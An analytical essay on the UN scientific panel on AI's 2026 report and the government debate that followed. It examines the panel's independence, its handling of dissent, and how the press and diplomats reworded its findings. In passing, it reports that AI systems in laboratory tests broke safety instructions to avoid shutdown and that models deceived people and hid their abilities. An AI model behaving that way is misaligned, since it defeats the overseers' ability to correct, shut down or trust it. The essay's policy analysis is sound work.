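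The panel's members come from 37 countries, with two each from China, Germany and the United States. Most are computer scientists, but they also include a philosopher and a journalist, Maria Ressa of the Philippines. Ressa co-chairs the panel with Yoshua Bengio, who also leads the International AI Safety Report. The panel cites that report for several of its claims about risk, so governments that quote both as independent confirmation of a danger would sometimes be counting one source twice.

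Oweke doubts that the panel can be independent of the AI industry, because four of its members work mainly for large American technology companies. He notes that some of those companies have been accused of suppressing unfavourable research by their own staff. The rules allow such appointments. Members must disclose their interests but need not give them up, and the resolution does not require the disclosures to be published. The limit of two members per affiliation applies to each company separately, not to the industry as a whole.

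There is a case for including the four company researchers, since they know the most capable models better than outsiders do. The report also criticises companies for designing the tests of their own products and says that assurance of safety "largely depends on developer goodwill", so it does not obviously favour these members' employers. But readers cannot check whether the panel would have been harsher without the four researchers.

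Governments also wanted to protect the panel from the UN itself. Oweke writes that UN agencies compete for money and mandates, and that member states were unwilling to put the UN's digital office in charge of the panel's secretariat. The office coordinates it anyway, and the report by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) lists the office's head, Amandeep Singh Gill, as coordinator. The report also lists three drafting assistants from the UN's university and nine rapporteurs from UN bodies. The drafting assistants answer to the panel on substance.

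The panel assumes that the UN is the "foremost global forum" for risks of this scale, and calls a UN platform "one promising option" for talks between companies, governments and scientists. Members could have reached that view independently, but it is also one that a UN secretariat would welcome. *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026) argues that it remains unclear how the panel understands, secures and demonstrates its independence.

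### Four differences from the climate panel

| | IPCC | UN panel on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes | Hundreds of scientists, whom an elected bureau selects | 40 appointed members, with drafting help from UN staff |
| Who approves | Governments, line by line for the summary | The members themselves |
| How often | Every five to seven years | Every year, with shorter briefs in between |
| How dissent is recorded | Early rules let differing views go on record on request | No rule in the resolution; a general disclaimer in the report |

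At the report's launch, Bengio defended the lack of government approval. According to an automatic transcript from the United Nations, he told reporters that when facts mix with preferences, "the truth gets distorted", and gave the political wrangling over the IPCC's summaries as an example.

Governments spoke to the panel before it published its report. Bengio recalled that at a session with the General Assembly on 19 June, member states asked many questions about the gap between countries that have advanced AI and those that do not. Nothing in the public record suggests that they saw a draft or asked for changes. The gap was already prominent in the panel's work, and three of the report's eight main findings concern the concentration of AI or unequal access to it.

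The yearly timetable suits a technology that changes quickly, but it leaves little time for review. The panel first met in March 2026. Its members met once in person, for three days, and more than 60 times online, and Ressa said they wrote the report in about a month and a half. They describe it as a basis for "wider consultation with external experts", which means much of that consultation will come after publication. IPCC authors, by comparison, revise their chapters over three drafts before governments see the final summary. Oweke adds that the panel's short briefs receive less scientific scrutiny than its annual reports.

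Haste may explain some slips. In one chapter the panel states that about 60% of American employment in 2018 was in jobs that had not existed in 1940. The executive summary, the only part most governments will read, gives the year as 1945 and leaves out the United States, so the finding seems to apply to the whole world.

Panel members who disagree with the text have less protection than their counterparts on the International AI Safety Report, who have a right to have their dissent printed.

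### A mandate to record disagreement

The panel describes its task as "to document international scientific consensus and disagreements". In resolution 79/325, governments asked only for assessments "synthesizing and analysing existing research", and the words "consensus" and "disagreement" do not appear in the text. Governments had also removed the phrase "scientific consensus" from the drafts of the Global Digital Compact. The panel therefore set itself a stricter standard than governments had required, and it is fair to judge its report by that standard.

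The panel's first report begins with a disclaimer that it represents "a broad consensus among its members" and that "no member is expected to endorse every single point". Members also affirm their "broad, but not unilateral, agreement" (presumably meaning "unanimous"). A reader can infer that some members disagreed with some points, but not which members or which points.

Ressa, however, told reporters that everything in the report was "the minimum we all agree on". Either she overstated the agreement or the disclaimer is unnecessary. She also said that 40 scientists who have to agree "build toward the center", and called the result "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". But moving towards the centre removes the most sceptical views as well as the most alarming ones, so some members may have thought the final text too alarming.

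### Catastrophe and control

The panel's main warning is that the gap between AI's growing capabilities and methods for managing its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". It does not define "catastrophic" or estimate a probability. Its example is untrained people misusing AI for fraud, cyberattacks, disinformation, biotechnology and financial manipulation. This list groups risks of very different sizes, since a new pathogen could kill millions of people and most frauds do far less harm. The chapters mention neither extinction nor existential risk.

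The wording is about as strong as the Bletchley Declaration's "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm". No government could overrule the panel's scientists, yet they chose much the same language as diplomats had in 2023. This is some evidence that the consensus rule among governments was not the only thing keeping "extinction" out of the earlier text, but it is not strong evidence, because the panel's members also had to agree with one another.

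The panel is blunter about control. It says that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous AI "are lacking", and that there are "no scientific guarantees" that AI agents, which can plan and act towards a goal by themselves, will follow instructions. The summary adds that AI systems in laboratory settings have broken safety instructions to avoid being shut down. An earlier government text would probably have qualified all these claims with the word "potential".

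The summary is firmer than one of the chapters behind it, in which the panel writes that methods for keeping control "remain underdeveloped", implying that some exist. The chapter's only citation for this is *Corrigibility*, a 2015 theoretical paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. One of its four authors, Eliezer Yudkowsky, has put the risk from AI at over 95%. The paper predates today's language models, so it cannot show how good current methods are. The claim may well be true, and elsewhere the panel cites recent experiments on deception.

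In another chapter, the panel states that as AI agents gain autonomy, the risk of losing control of them "grows significantly". It cites no study for this and does not estimate how large the risk already was. It ends the chapter by calling for preparation so that society does not "build and deploy systems with a potential for catastrophic harm". Governments at Bletchley had said that the most advanced models have that potential. Read literally, the two statements together would mean that nobody should build such models. The panel surely did not intend this, because its mandate rules out telling governments what to do and much of the report is about giving more countries access to AI.

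The report states present harms more plainly than any summit declaration has. It reports that criminals have used AI in cyberattacks, and it cites an estimate that 1.2 million children in 11 countries have had their images turned into sexual deepfakes. The summary slightly overstates the evidence for one harm. It links chatbots that flatter their users to "documented deaths", but a later chapter explains that this link is an allegation in court cases.

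### Where the panel reports disagreement

Unlike the IPCC, the panel has no scale for confidence or likelihood. It uses "confident" only in the ordinary sense, mainly in a list of seven subjects on which it cannot yet draw confident conclusions. These include productivity, jobs, the environment and the malicious use of biology. The list, which is meant only to give examples, does not include loss of control. The report names no member as disagreeing and has no dissenting footnote or appendix.

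Disagreement among outside experts appears mostly in the chapter on economics, which presents it best because a government can see how far apart the forecasts of AI's economic effect are. In the chapter's words, they "span an order of magnitude". A cautious estimate is that AI will add less than 1% to productivity over ten years. Others expect the economy to be 5% to 7% larger than it would have been. In one scenario of full automation, output rises about tenfold while wages fall sharply.

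The panel also tries to explain the gap, citing in a footnote a survey in which most of the disagreement among experts remained even when they assumed the same rate of AI progress, because they expected labour markets to respond differently. At the launch press conference, Bengio said nearly the opposite, that economists usually disagree because they have "a different mental picture of where AI will go".

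The same footnote reveals a mistake in the main text. In the footnote, economists forecast total productivity growth of 1.2% a year, but the chapter presents this figure as AI's contribution. Other inventions and better management also raise productivity, so if the footnote is correct, the panel credited AI with growth from every source.

The panel cites a study that found relative employment fell by about 15% among young Americans in occupations exposed to AI, and contrasts it with Danish data showing almost no effect. It treats this difference as evidence that AI has different effects under different institutions. The results could also differ because of the studies' methods or the workers they covered. The panel later says that current research allows no clear conclusion about jobs, which is the safer reading of the evidence.

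A box on elections says that "some experts" associate recent cases with AI-enabled interference and that others dispute this. An earlier chapter leaves out the dispute and says there are "documented cases" of deepfakes "heavily" influencing elections. The claim hardened within one report, probably because different people wrote the two passages.

Experts disagree most about loss of control, but the panel reports no disagreement about it. The International AI Safety Report, which the panel cites for other claims, describes this disagreement.

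In the panel's defence, many sceptics could accept its most prominent statements about control. Someone who thinks a catastrophe almost impossible can still agree that no method guarantees obedience and that models have misbehaved in laboratories. The dispute is about what those facts imply for the future, and the panel gives no probability. But it does say that the risk is growing significantly, and a minister who read this without any mention of sceptics would think that scientists broadly agreed. Leaving the sceptics out therefore distorts the state of expert opinion, and scientists did this without any government asking them to.

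Bengio was more forthcoming about the future when he spoke to reporters. He said some researchers think AI has reached a plateau, though he saw no evidence for this, and others expect the exponential trend to continue. He said the report "really hammers" this uncertainty, but its chapter on AI science describes a single path, from reasoning models through networks of agents to, "ultimately, self-improving systems". The panel calls the trajectories "possible" in the chapter's heading but sets out no alternative in which progress stops.

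### From software tasks to all tasks

The panel's executive summary cites "one study" which found that "the length of certain software tasks" AI can complete had been doubling every four to seven months. The study comes from METR, which measures a task's length by how long it takes skilled people, then finds the length at which an AI model succeeds half the time. The panel describes the finding accurately, specifying that it comes from one study and concerns the length of software tasks.

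News coverage dropped much of this within days. UN News (2026), the UN's own news service, wrote that "researchers say the complexity of tasks" has been doubling every few months. Engadget's *UN report says policymakers are struggling to keep up* also referred to the complexity of tasks in general. Reuters' *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns* (2026) kept the four-to-seven-month figure but, citing the report, applied it to AI's "task complexity".

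| Who | What doubles | Change from the summary |
|---|---|---|
| The panel, in its summary | Length of certain software tasks, in one study | None |
| The panel, in a chart caption | "Complexity" of software and research tasks | Length becomes complexity |
| Bengio, at the launch | "Technical progress", by "some metrics" | Omission of software and of tasks |
| UN News | Complexity of tasks, as "researchers say" | Omission of software; hardening of one study into a general view |
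| Engadget | Complexity of tasks | Omission of software; lost attribution to the study |
| Reuters | AI's "task complexity" | Omission of software; lost attribution to the study |

The change from length to complexity fits none of the five kinds of change, because it replaces one quantity with another. Filling in a thousand simple forms takes a long time but is not complex. Journalists may not have been to blame, since the panel itself used "complexity" in the caption of a chart of METR's results. The press release does not contain the claim, so reporters must have found it elsewhere, possibly in the report or in one another's stories.

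Leaving out "software" matters more, because a reader of the Reuters story could think that AI's ability to nurse patients or negotiate contracts was doubling twice a year. The panel lists working with physical systems and carrying out complex projects among AI's remaining weaknesses. It also has broader evidence of acceleration, an index of about 40 tests. The index's score has risen nearly twice as fast since April 2024, but that rate is measured in points per year and does not show anything doubling.

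The two ends of the four-to-seven-month range also lead to very different results. Suppose an AI system can do tasks that take a person four hours. After two years, that task length would grow to about 43 hours, roughly one working week, if it doubled every seven months, and to 256 hours, more than six working weeks, if it doubled every four. The panel's chart of METR's results shows a doubling time of 6.6 months before October 2024 and 4.6 months since. The news stories exaggerated how much of human work this growth applied to, but not its speed.

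The simplification was avoidable. The Irish Examiner's *Seven takeaways from the latest artificial intelligence safety report* covered a similar claim in the International AI Safety Report and, with only a few extra words, kept both "a study" and "certain software engineering tasks".

### From no guarantee to harm "to science"

The second claim first appeared in the press release that the United Nations (2026) issued with the report, where Bengio says that science "currently cannot guarantee" that AI "will not cause catastrophic harm" as its capabilities increase. That sentence is not in the report. The panel says in the report that nothing guarantees AI agents will follow instructions and, separately, that poor risk management may lead to catastrophe. Bengio was entitled to combine these two points in a statement of his own.

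His sentence sounds more alarming than it is. Like "there is potential for catastrophic harm", it is true whenever the probability is above zero, so all ten of the invented experts could have signed it.

Le Poidevin opens the Reuters story by writing that a UN panel had warned there were "no guarantees the technology will not cause catastrophic harm". The remark came from one co-chair, Bengio, but the opening presents it as a collective finding of all 40 members. The change is mild, because Bengio was speaking in the panel's press release and the story quotes him correctly two paragraphs later.

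The Jerusalem Post published the same story under an accurate headline about AI outpacing scientific understanding. But the title in the page's code, which search engines and link previews can display, is *UN panel warns AI could cause catastrophic harm to science*. This makes science the victim of the harm rather than the source of the missing guarantee. The newspaper introduced this error, which fits none of the five kinds of change. Neither Reuters nor the panel had written anything like it. The page was updated 16 minutes after publication, so an editor may have corrected the visible headline and missed the one in the code.

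UN officials also made the findings sound firmer. In the press release they say that safeguards "cannot keep pace" with AI, and the web page for the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* calls this the report's central warning. The panel had written that AI development is already exceeding the capacity to manage its risks, which leaves open whether safeguards could catch up. Gill, the coordinator of the secretariat, says in the same release that the report's findings on inequality are "independently verified", but the panel's job was to review existing research, and it had about three months to do so.

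The Chinese state news agency Xinhua weakened one of the warnings in the press release. Ressa says there that the risks "to societies, to security, and to our species" are too high, but Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) quotes her as saying only that "the risks ... are too high". The cut removed the press release's only reference to a danger to humanity as a species. Xinhua may have been saving space, and it quotes Bengio's remark about catastrophic harm in full.

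## Governments and the panel after the report, July to December 2026

The UN panel's co-chairs presented their report to governments on 6 July 2026, five days after publishing it, at the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva. Member states had created the panel and this yearly meeting in the same resolution. Delegations from 163 countries attended, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. Governments had no declaration to negotiate, so they could ignore the panel's findings but had no text to remove them from. The ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, who chaired the Dialogue, would instead summarise it afterwards in their own words.

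### A different third warning

At the report's launch, Maria Ressa gave reporters three headlines: "pace is not slowing, the power is concentrating, and control is not guaranteed" (United Nations transcript). When Guterres opened the Dialogue, he also listed three warnings from the science. He kept Ressa's first two, on speed and power, but replaced her warning about control with one that AI-generated lies are as persuasive as the truth.

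The panel had reported that danger too. Guterres also touched on control when discussing speed, saying that AI systems act with "less and less human oversight". But he did not tell delegates that nobody can guarantee AI will follow instructions. The ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, later presented his three warnings as the report's key takeaways.

According to the United Nations' automatic transcript, *Setting the Scene*, Guterres also called AI systems "no longer tools awaiting instruction". Experts disagree about whether even future systems will be more than tools. He may have meant only that AI agents already write code and act online with little supervision, which is much less controversial.

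A few minutes later, Yoshua Bengio, speaking for the panel, told delegates that there were "still no known technical guarantees" that AI would follow instructions, norms or laws, and that tests had shown models deceiving people and hiding their abilities. He added that nobody could predict whether progress would continue, speed up or level off. He also called the current path "seriously dangerous", but presented this as his own opinion. The panel member who presented the findings on security was less careful, listing "bias, sycophancy, loss of control" together as failures of alignment. Chatbots already show bias and flatter their users, but many experts doubt that people will ever lose control of AI.

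### What governments said

The organisers titled the session for government statements "Harnessing the Benefits of AI for All", which did little to encourage warnings. Most speakers had three minutes before the microphone switched off.

The American representative ran out of time mid-sentence. In the part of her statement that the United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward* records, she did not mention the panel or use the words "risk" or "safety". She called industry "a core partner in AI security" because companies, unlike governments, were "intimately aware" of where AI was heading. She said that only voluntary cooperation between governments and industry was agile enough to deal with problems as they arose.

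The United States and the panel's supporters therefore disagree about which experts governments should listen to. Still, the United States was taking part. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* reports that in September 2025, the day before the UN launched the Dialogue, American officials had strongly opposed all multilateral governance of AI.

China's industry minister supported the UN as the "primary channel" for governing AI. He argued that all countries have an equal right to develop the technology, and that Chinese open-source models had made it cheaper to adopt. He said only two things about danger, that AI brings "unforeseen risk and challenges" and that governments should balance development with safety. He did not repeat what China had said it wanted in the Security Council three years earlier, which was to prevent "risks beyond human control" and keep the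 ability to "press the pause button". That may reflect his job and the session's title more than a change in Chinese policy.

Uruguay spoke for the Group of 77, the developing countries' bloc. In its written statement, the group called AI "first and foremost, a development issue" and said that the panel's report "confirms, through scientific evidence" many concerns that developing countries had raised. This is accurate about the concentration of AI and unequal access to it, but the group did not mention the report's findings on control. It also said that the evidence confirmed a need to "focus on implementation", by which it meant money, skills and technology for poorer countries. Evidence of unequal access can support that priority, but it cannot show that reducing the inequality matters more than making AI safe.

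The written statement recognises the importance of "safe, secure, trustworthy" AI and human oversight only near the end, and the Uruguayan speaker ran out of time before reaching that passage.

Zambia spoke for a group of countries that promotes cooperation on AI skills and infrastructure, and that China said it would use to support the Global South. According to the automatic transcript, which may be wrong, the group started from the premise that AI "is a safe, secure, and trustworthy technology". The General Assembly's 2024 resolutions use those adjectives for the kind of AI that governments want, so the statement as transcribed presents a goal as a fact. An hour or two earlier, Bengio had told the same audience that nobody could guarantee AI's behaviour.

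Developing countries took different positions. Indonesia's minister summed up her country's position as "capacity before compliance", meaning that poorer countries need help before they can follow demanding rules. Eswatini's prime minister wanted enforceable rules and said that AI systems must not "determine their own growth path outside clear human authority". This was among the closest statements by any government in Geneva to the panel's warning about control. Bahrain announced exploratory work on a possible global treaty about AI's risks.

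Speakers also used the word "existential" with different meanings. Georgia's president called for "effectively preventing existential risks", after warning that humanity could lose control of its language and culture to AI. Saudi Arabia's minister wanted governments to declare AI an "existential necessity" for people and the planet. Counting uses of the word would group these two speakers together, although the Saudi minister was worried about countries having too little AI.

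### The co-chairs' summary

The two co-chairs, both ambassadors, published their 18-page summary on 8 September. *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, from the UN's digital office (ODET), reproduces its main conclusions. The co-chairs identified four "areas of emerging convergence": the promise of AI for development, the divides between countries, human rights and the protection of children, and the need for cooperation. The table compares these four areas with findings from the panel's report and its presentation in Geneva.

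| The panel's finding | The co-chairs' four areas | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AI already brings benefits in science, health and farming | AI "holds significant promise" | Repeated |
| Access to AI does not guarantee benefits | Countries need "capacity, not access alone" | Repeated |
| AI harms children, for example through sexual deepfakes | Children need protection from "AI-related harms" | Repeated without examples |
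| A few companies and countries control the most advanced AI | "Persistent divides" affect which countries benefit | Softened |
| Poor management of AI's risks may lead to catastrophe | AI's opportunities must be "weighed against its risks" | Softened |
| AI's capabilities are growing fast | None | Absent |
| AI-generated falsehoods persuade as well as the truth | None | Absent |
| Assurance of safety depends largely on developers' goodwill | None | Absent |
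| Nothing guarantees that AI will follow instructions | None | Absent |

The panel's term, "concentration", described who holds the computing power, including a handful of companies. The co-chairs wrote instead of "divides", which described what other countries lack and which no company or powerful government would object to.

The co-chairs were reporting where governments agreed, and few governments had talked about losing control of AI. Their list of four areas may therefore describe the meeting accurately, even though it omits loss of control. It would mislead only readers who took it as a summary of the science. Readers are fairly likely to do that, because the UN promotes the Dialogue as a discussion "informed by independent science".

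The ambassadors' own priorities may also have played a part. Global Issues' *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of 'catastrophic harm'* (2026) reprints interviews given before the meeting. In them, Bengio spoke of deceptive AI behaviour and catastrophic harm, while the ambassadors talked about better public services, the gap between rich and poor countries, and the use of AI for propaganda. So even before any government had spoken in Geneva, the ambassadors had a reason to write about development first.

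The co-chairs write in the summary that AI has "social, economic, ethical, cultural, linguistic and technical implications". The same six adjectives appear in the same order in the Dialogue's mandate from August 2025, as the United Nations quotes it, before the panel's report. Because this is agreed language, its reappearance does not show that governments had learned anything from the scientists. The organisers had titled one of the meeting's themes "Safe, secure and trustworthy AI", but none of those three adjectives appears in the four areas of convergence.

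Outside the four areas, the co-chairs did note that views still differ on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance", according to the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026). This is a disagreement between governments about what to do, which is a separate matter from how dangerous experts think AI is.

Some accounts made the meeting sound more decisive than it was. On 9 July, the Chinese state news agency Xinhua published *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system*, in which Zhang (2026) reported that the Dialogue had "called for" such a system. Individual speakers had called for one, but the governments had adopted nothing. Zhang mentioned the panel's report only in the last paragraph and gave none of its findings.

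### "Could kill us all by the end of the decade"

In early September Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, said that the people building AI thought it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". An engineer who had left Google DeepMind in July made similar comments. On 21 September, at an event in New York during the General Assembly's annual session, a reporter asked members of the UN panel about such statements. AFP's *UN AI experts warn against 'apocalyptic' rhetoric on risks* (2026) reports three answers.

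Joëlle Barral, a Google DeepMind executive who had presented the panel's findings on health and education in Geneva, said that scientists should work out what they know and what they don't, and that "investing in fear is not that helpful". Ressa said that people had long treated AI risk either as existential or as something that "doesn't really matter", and that the truth was "far more nuanced". Bengio distinguished what scientists know about the risks from what they can only "plausibly" extrapolate, where experts still disagree. He wanted a "global rational discussion" that covered both the uncertainty and the severity of the risks.

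Nobody on the panel confirmed or denied Coxon's claim about what developers believe. They would have had little evidence either way, since no survey in the record separates the staff of the leading AI companies from other experts. The word "could" also leaves open how likely developers think the outcome is. Forecasters in earlier tournaments were far less worried about this decade, putting the chance of a much smaller AI catastrophe by 2030 at 0.35% or less, though they did so before much of AI's recent progress. An accurate answer might have been that some developers fear extinction by 2030, many experts consider it very unlikely, and nobody knows how many developers share the fear.

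Barral addressed the tone of the warnings more than their truth. Someone can study the evidence calmly and still conclude that the danger is great. The head of her company had signed the extinction statement in 2023. Ressa's description of the public debate as two extremes leaves out the many researchers who take catastrophic risks seriously but think that some people overstate them. Ressa herself had warned in July of risks "to our species".

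Only Bengio reported the disagreement and explained what it was about. The panel had mentioned no disagreement about loss of control in its report.

The headline made the three members sound more united than they were, because it attributed to "UN AI experts" a call for calm that came mainly from Barral and Ressa. A reader who saw only the headline would probably think Bengio considered the danger exaggerated, when he had asked for a discussion of how severe it is. The headline also puts "apocalyptic" in quotation marks, but the word appears in none of the remarks AFP quotes.

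On the day of the event, Finlay (2026) reported in *We co-led the UN's dialogue on safe and secure AI* that the heads of several leading AI companies were publicly calling for slower development, citing loss of control, cyberattacks and bioterrorism. The fear Coxon described therefore extended beyond a few former employees, though the company heads had not necessarily endorsed his date.

### Washington and London

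On 29 September, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The commitments are voluntary, as the American representative in Geneva had said cooperation should be. Six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) have agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026). Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

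Outside auditing addresses a complaint that many independent experts share. In Geneva, a member of the UN panel had criticised companies for relying on "developers' goodwill" rather than "rigorous third-party auditing". In Seoul in 2024, companies had promised only to explain "how, if at all" outsiders were involved in assessing their models. The accord is firmer, but its similarity to the panel member's criticism does not show that the White House used the panel's work, and the American government had voted against appointing the panel's members. A company can hire an auditor without accepting any particular view of the danger, so the measure is little evidence of whether the signatories expect to lose control of AI.

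The name of the accord may cause confusion. Researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for AI that greatly surpasses people. The law firm Arnold & Porter (2026) explains in *What's In A Name?* that an executive order issued the same day as the accord directed federal agencies to use "Super Intelligence" for AI in general, without changing its legal definition. Experts who warn about superintelligence mean AI that does not yet exist, but an official using the new term could think they mean today's chatbots. An American promise to make "Super Intelligence" safe might also concern only ordinary software.

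Britain was more explicit about control. On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on governments to agree that humans must always remain in control of AI. He also warned that AI might soon reach a tipping point and begin to improve itself without human direction (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026, *We need to draw a line in the sand*). Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI.

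Burnham's warning resembles those of the company heads who in September had called for slower development, and those of safety researchers before them. The UN panel had also described self-improving systems as a possible end point of current progress, but it gave no date. Burnham suggested that the tipping point could be near, and timing is the part of the claim that experts find hardest to agree on.

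By early December, loss of control had thus returned to one government's official language, but not yet to a text adopted by many governments, because the compact was still only a proposal. Negotiation could easily weaken it, since a G20 government could accept "human oversight", as the General Assembly did in 2024, without accepting that AI might escape human control. The G20 also includes the United States, which rejects global governance of AI. *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (Business Quarter, 2026) reports that Burnham wants international principles to come before a British AI law, so for now his government has not had to turn its warning into binding rules.

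### The second Dialogue

Governments will meet again in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, with the ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea as co-chairs. The co-chairs have a harder task than their predecessors because, besides running the meeting, they must hold consultations in which governments "agree on common understandings on priority areas" for governing AI. The results will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact in September 2027. Governments will therefore have wording to negotiate, unlike in Geneva.

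The panel must present its findings at every Dialogue, and its next annual report will inform the meeting in May. Finlay, who heads the non-profit Partnership on AI, wrote her article with Costa Rica's technology minister, Paula Bogantes Zamora, after they had led the Dialogue's discussions on safety. They object that scientists and diplomats work separately, with "no structured way to talk to one another", and want a formal channel from the panel into the negotiations before May. The Center on International Cooperation, a research centre at New York University, similarly proposes using the panel's work as a "scientific compass" for the consultations and the structure of the meeting.

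Finlay and Bogantes Zamora also want a common safety baseline, built partly from the G7's Hiroshima code and the companies' commitments from Seoul. Reusing old wording here might restore useful detail, because the Hiroshima code's warning about models that copy themselves is more specific than anything in the co-chairs' four areas.

Bengio gave the main argument against closer ties when the panel launched its report. He said that making policy recommendations would make the panel's work "very politicized", which would damage its ability to provide evidence. Ressa added that staying out of policy made the report usable "in Washington and Beijing and Manila". The climate panel's experience supports their concern. Governments cut the figures on country groups from its 2014 summary because they expected negotiators to use the summary. Governments will also gain more from influencing the AI panel's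 findings as those findings have more effect on negotiated texts.

This argument applies most strongly to recommendations and government approval, but a formal channel could exist without either. Panel members could, for example, check whether a draft sentence about AI's risks matches their report and publish their answer without proposing a policy. Climate scientists do something similar when they judge amendments in approval sessions. But AI scientists would then have to take sides in disputes over wording during negotiations, and they still have no agreed rules for settling disputes among themselves.
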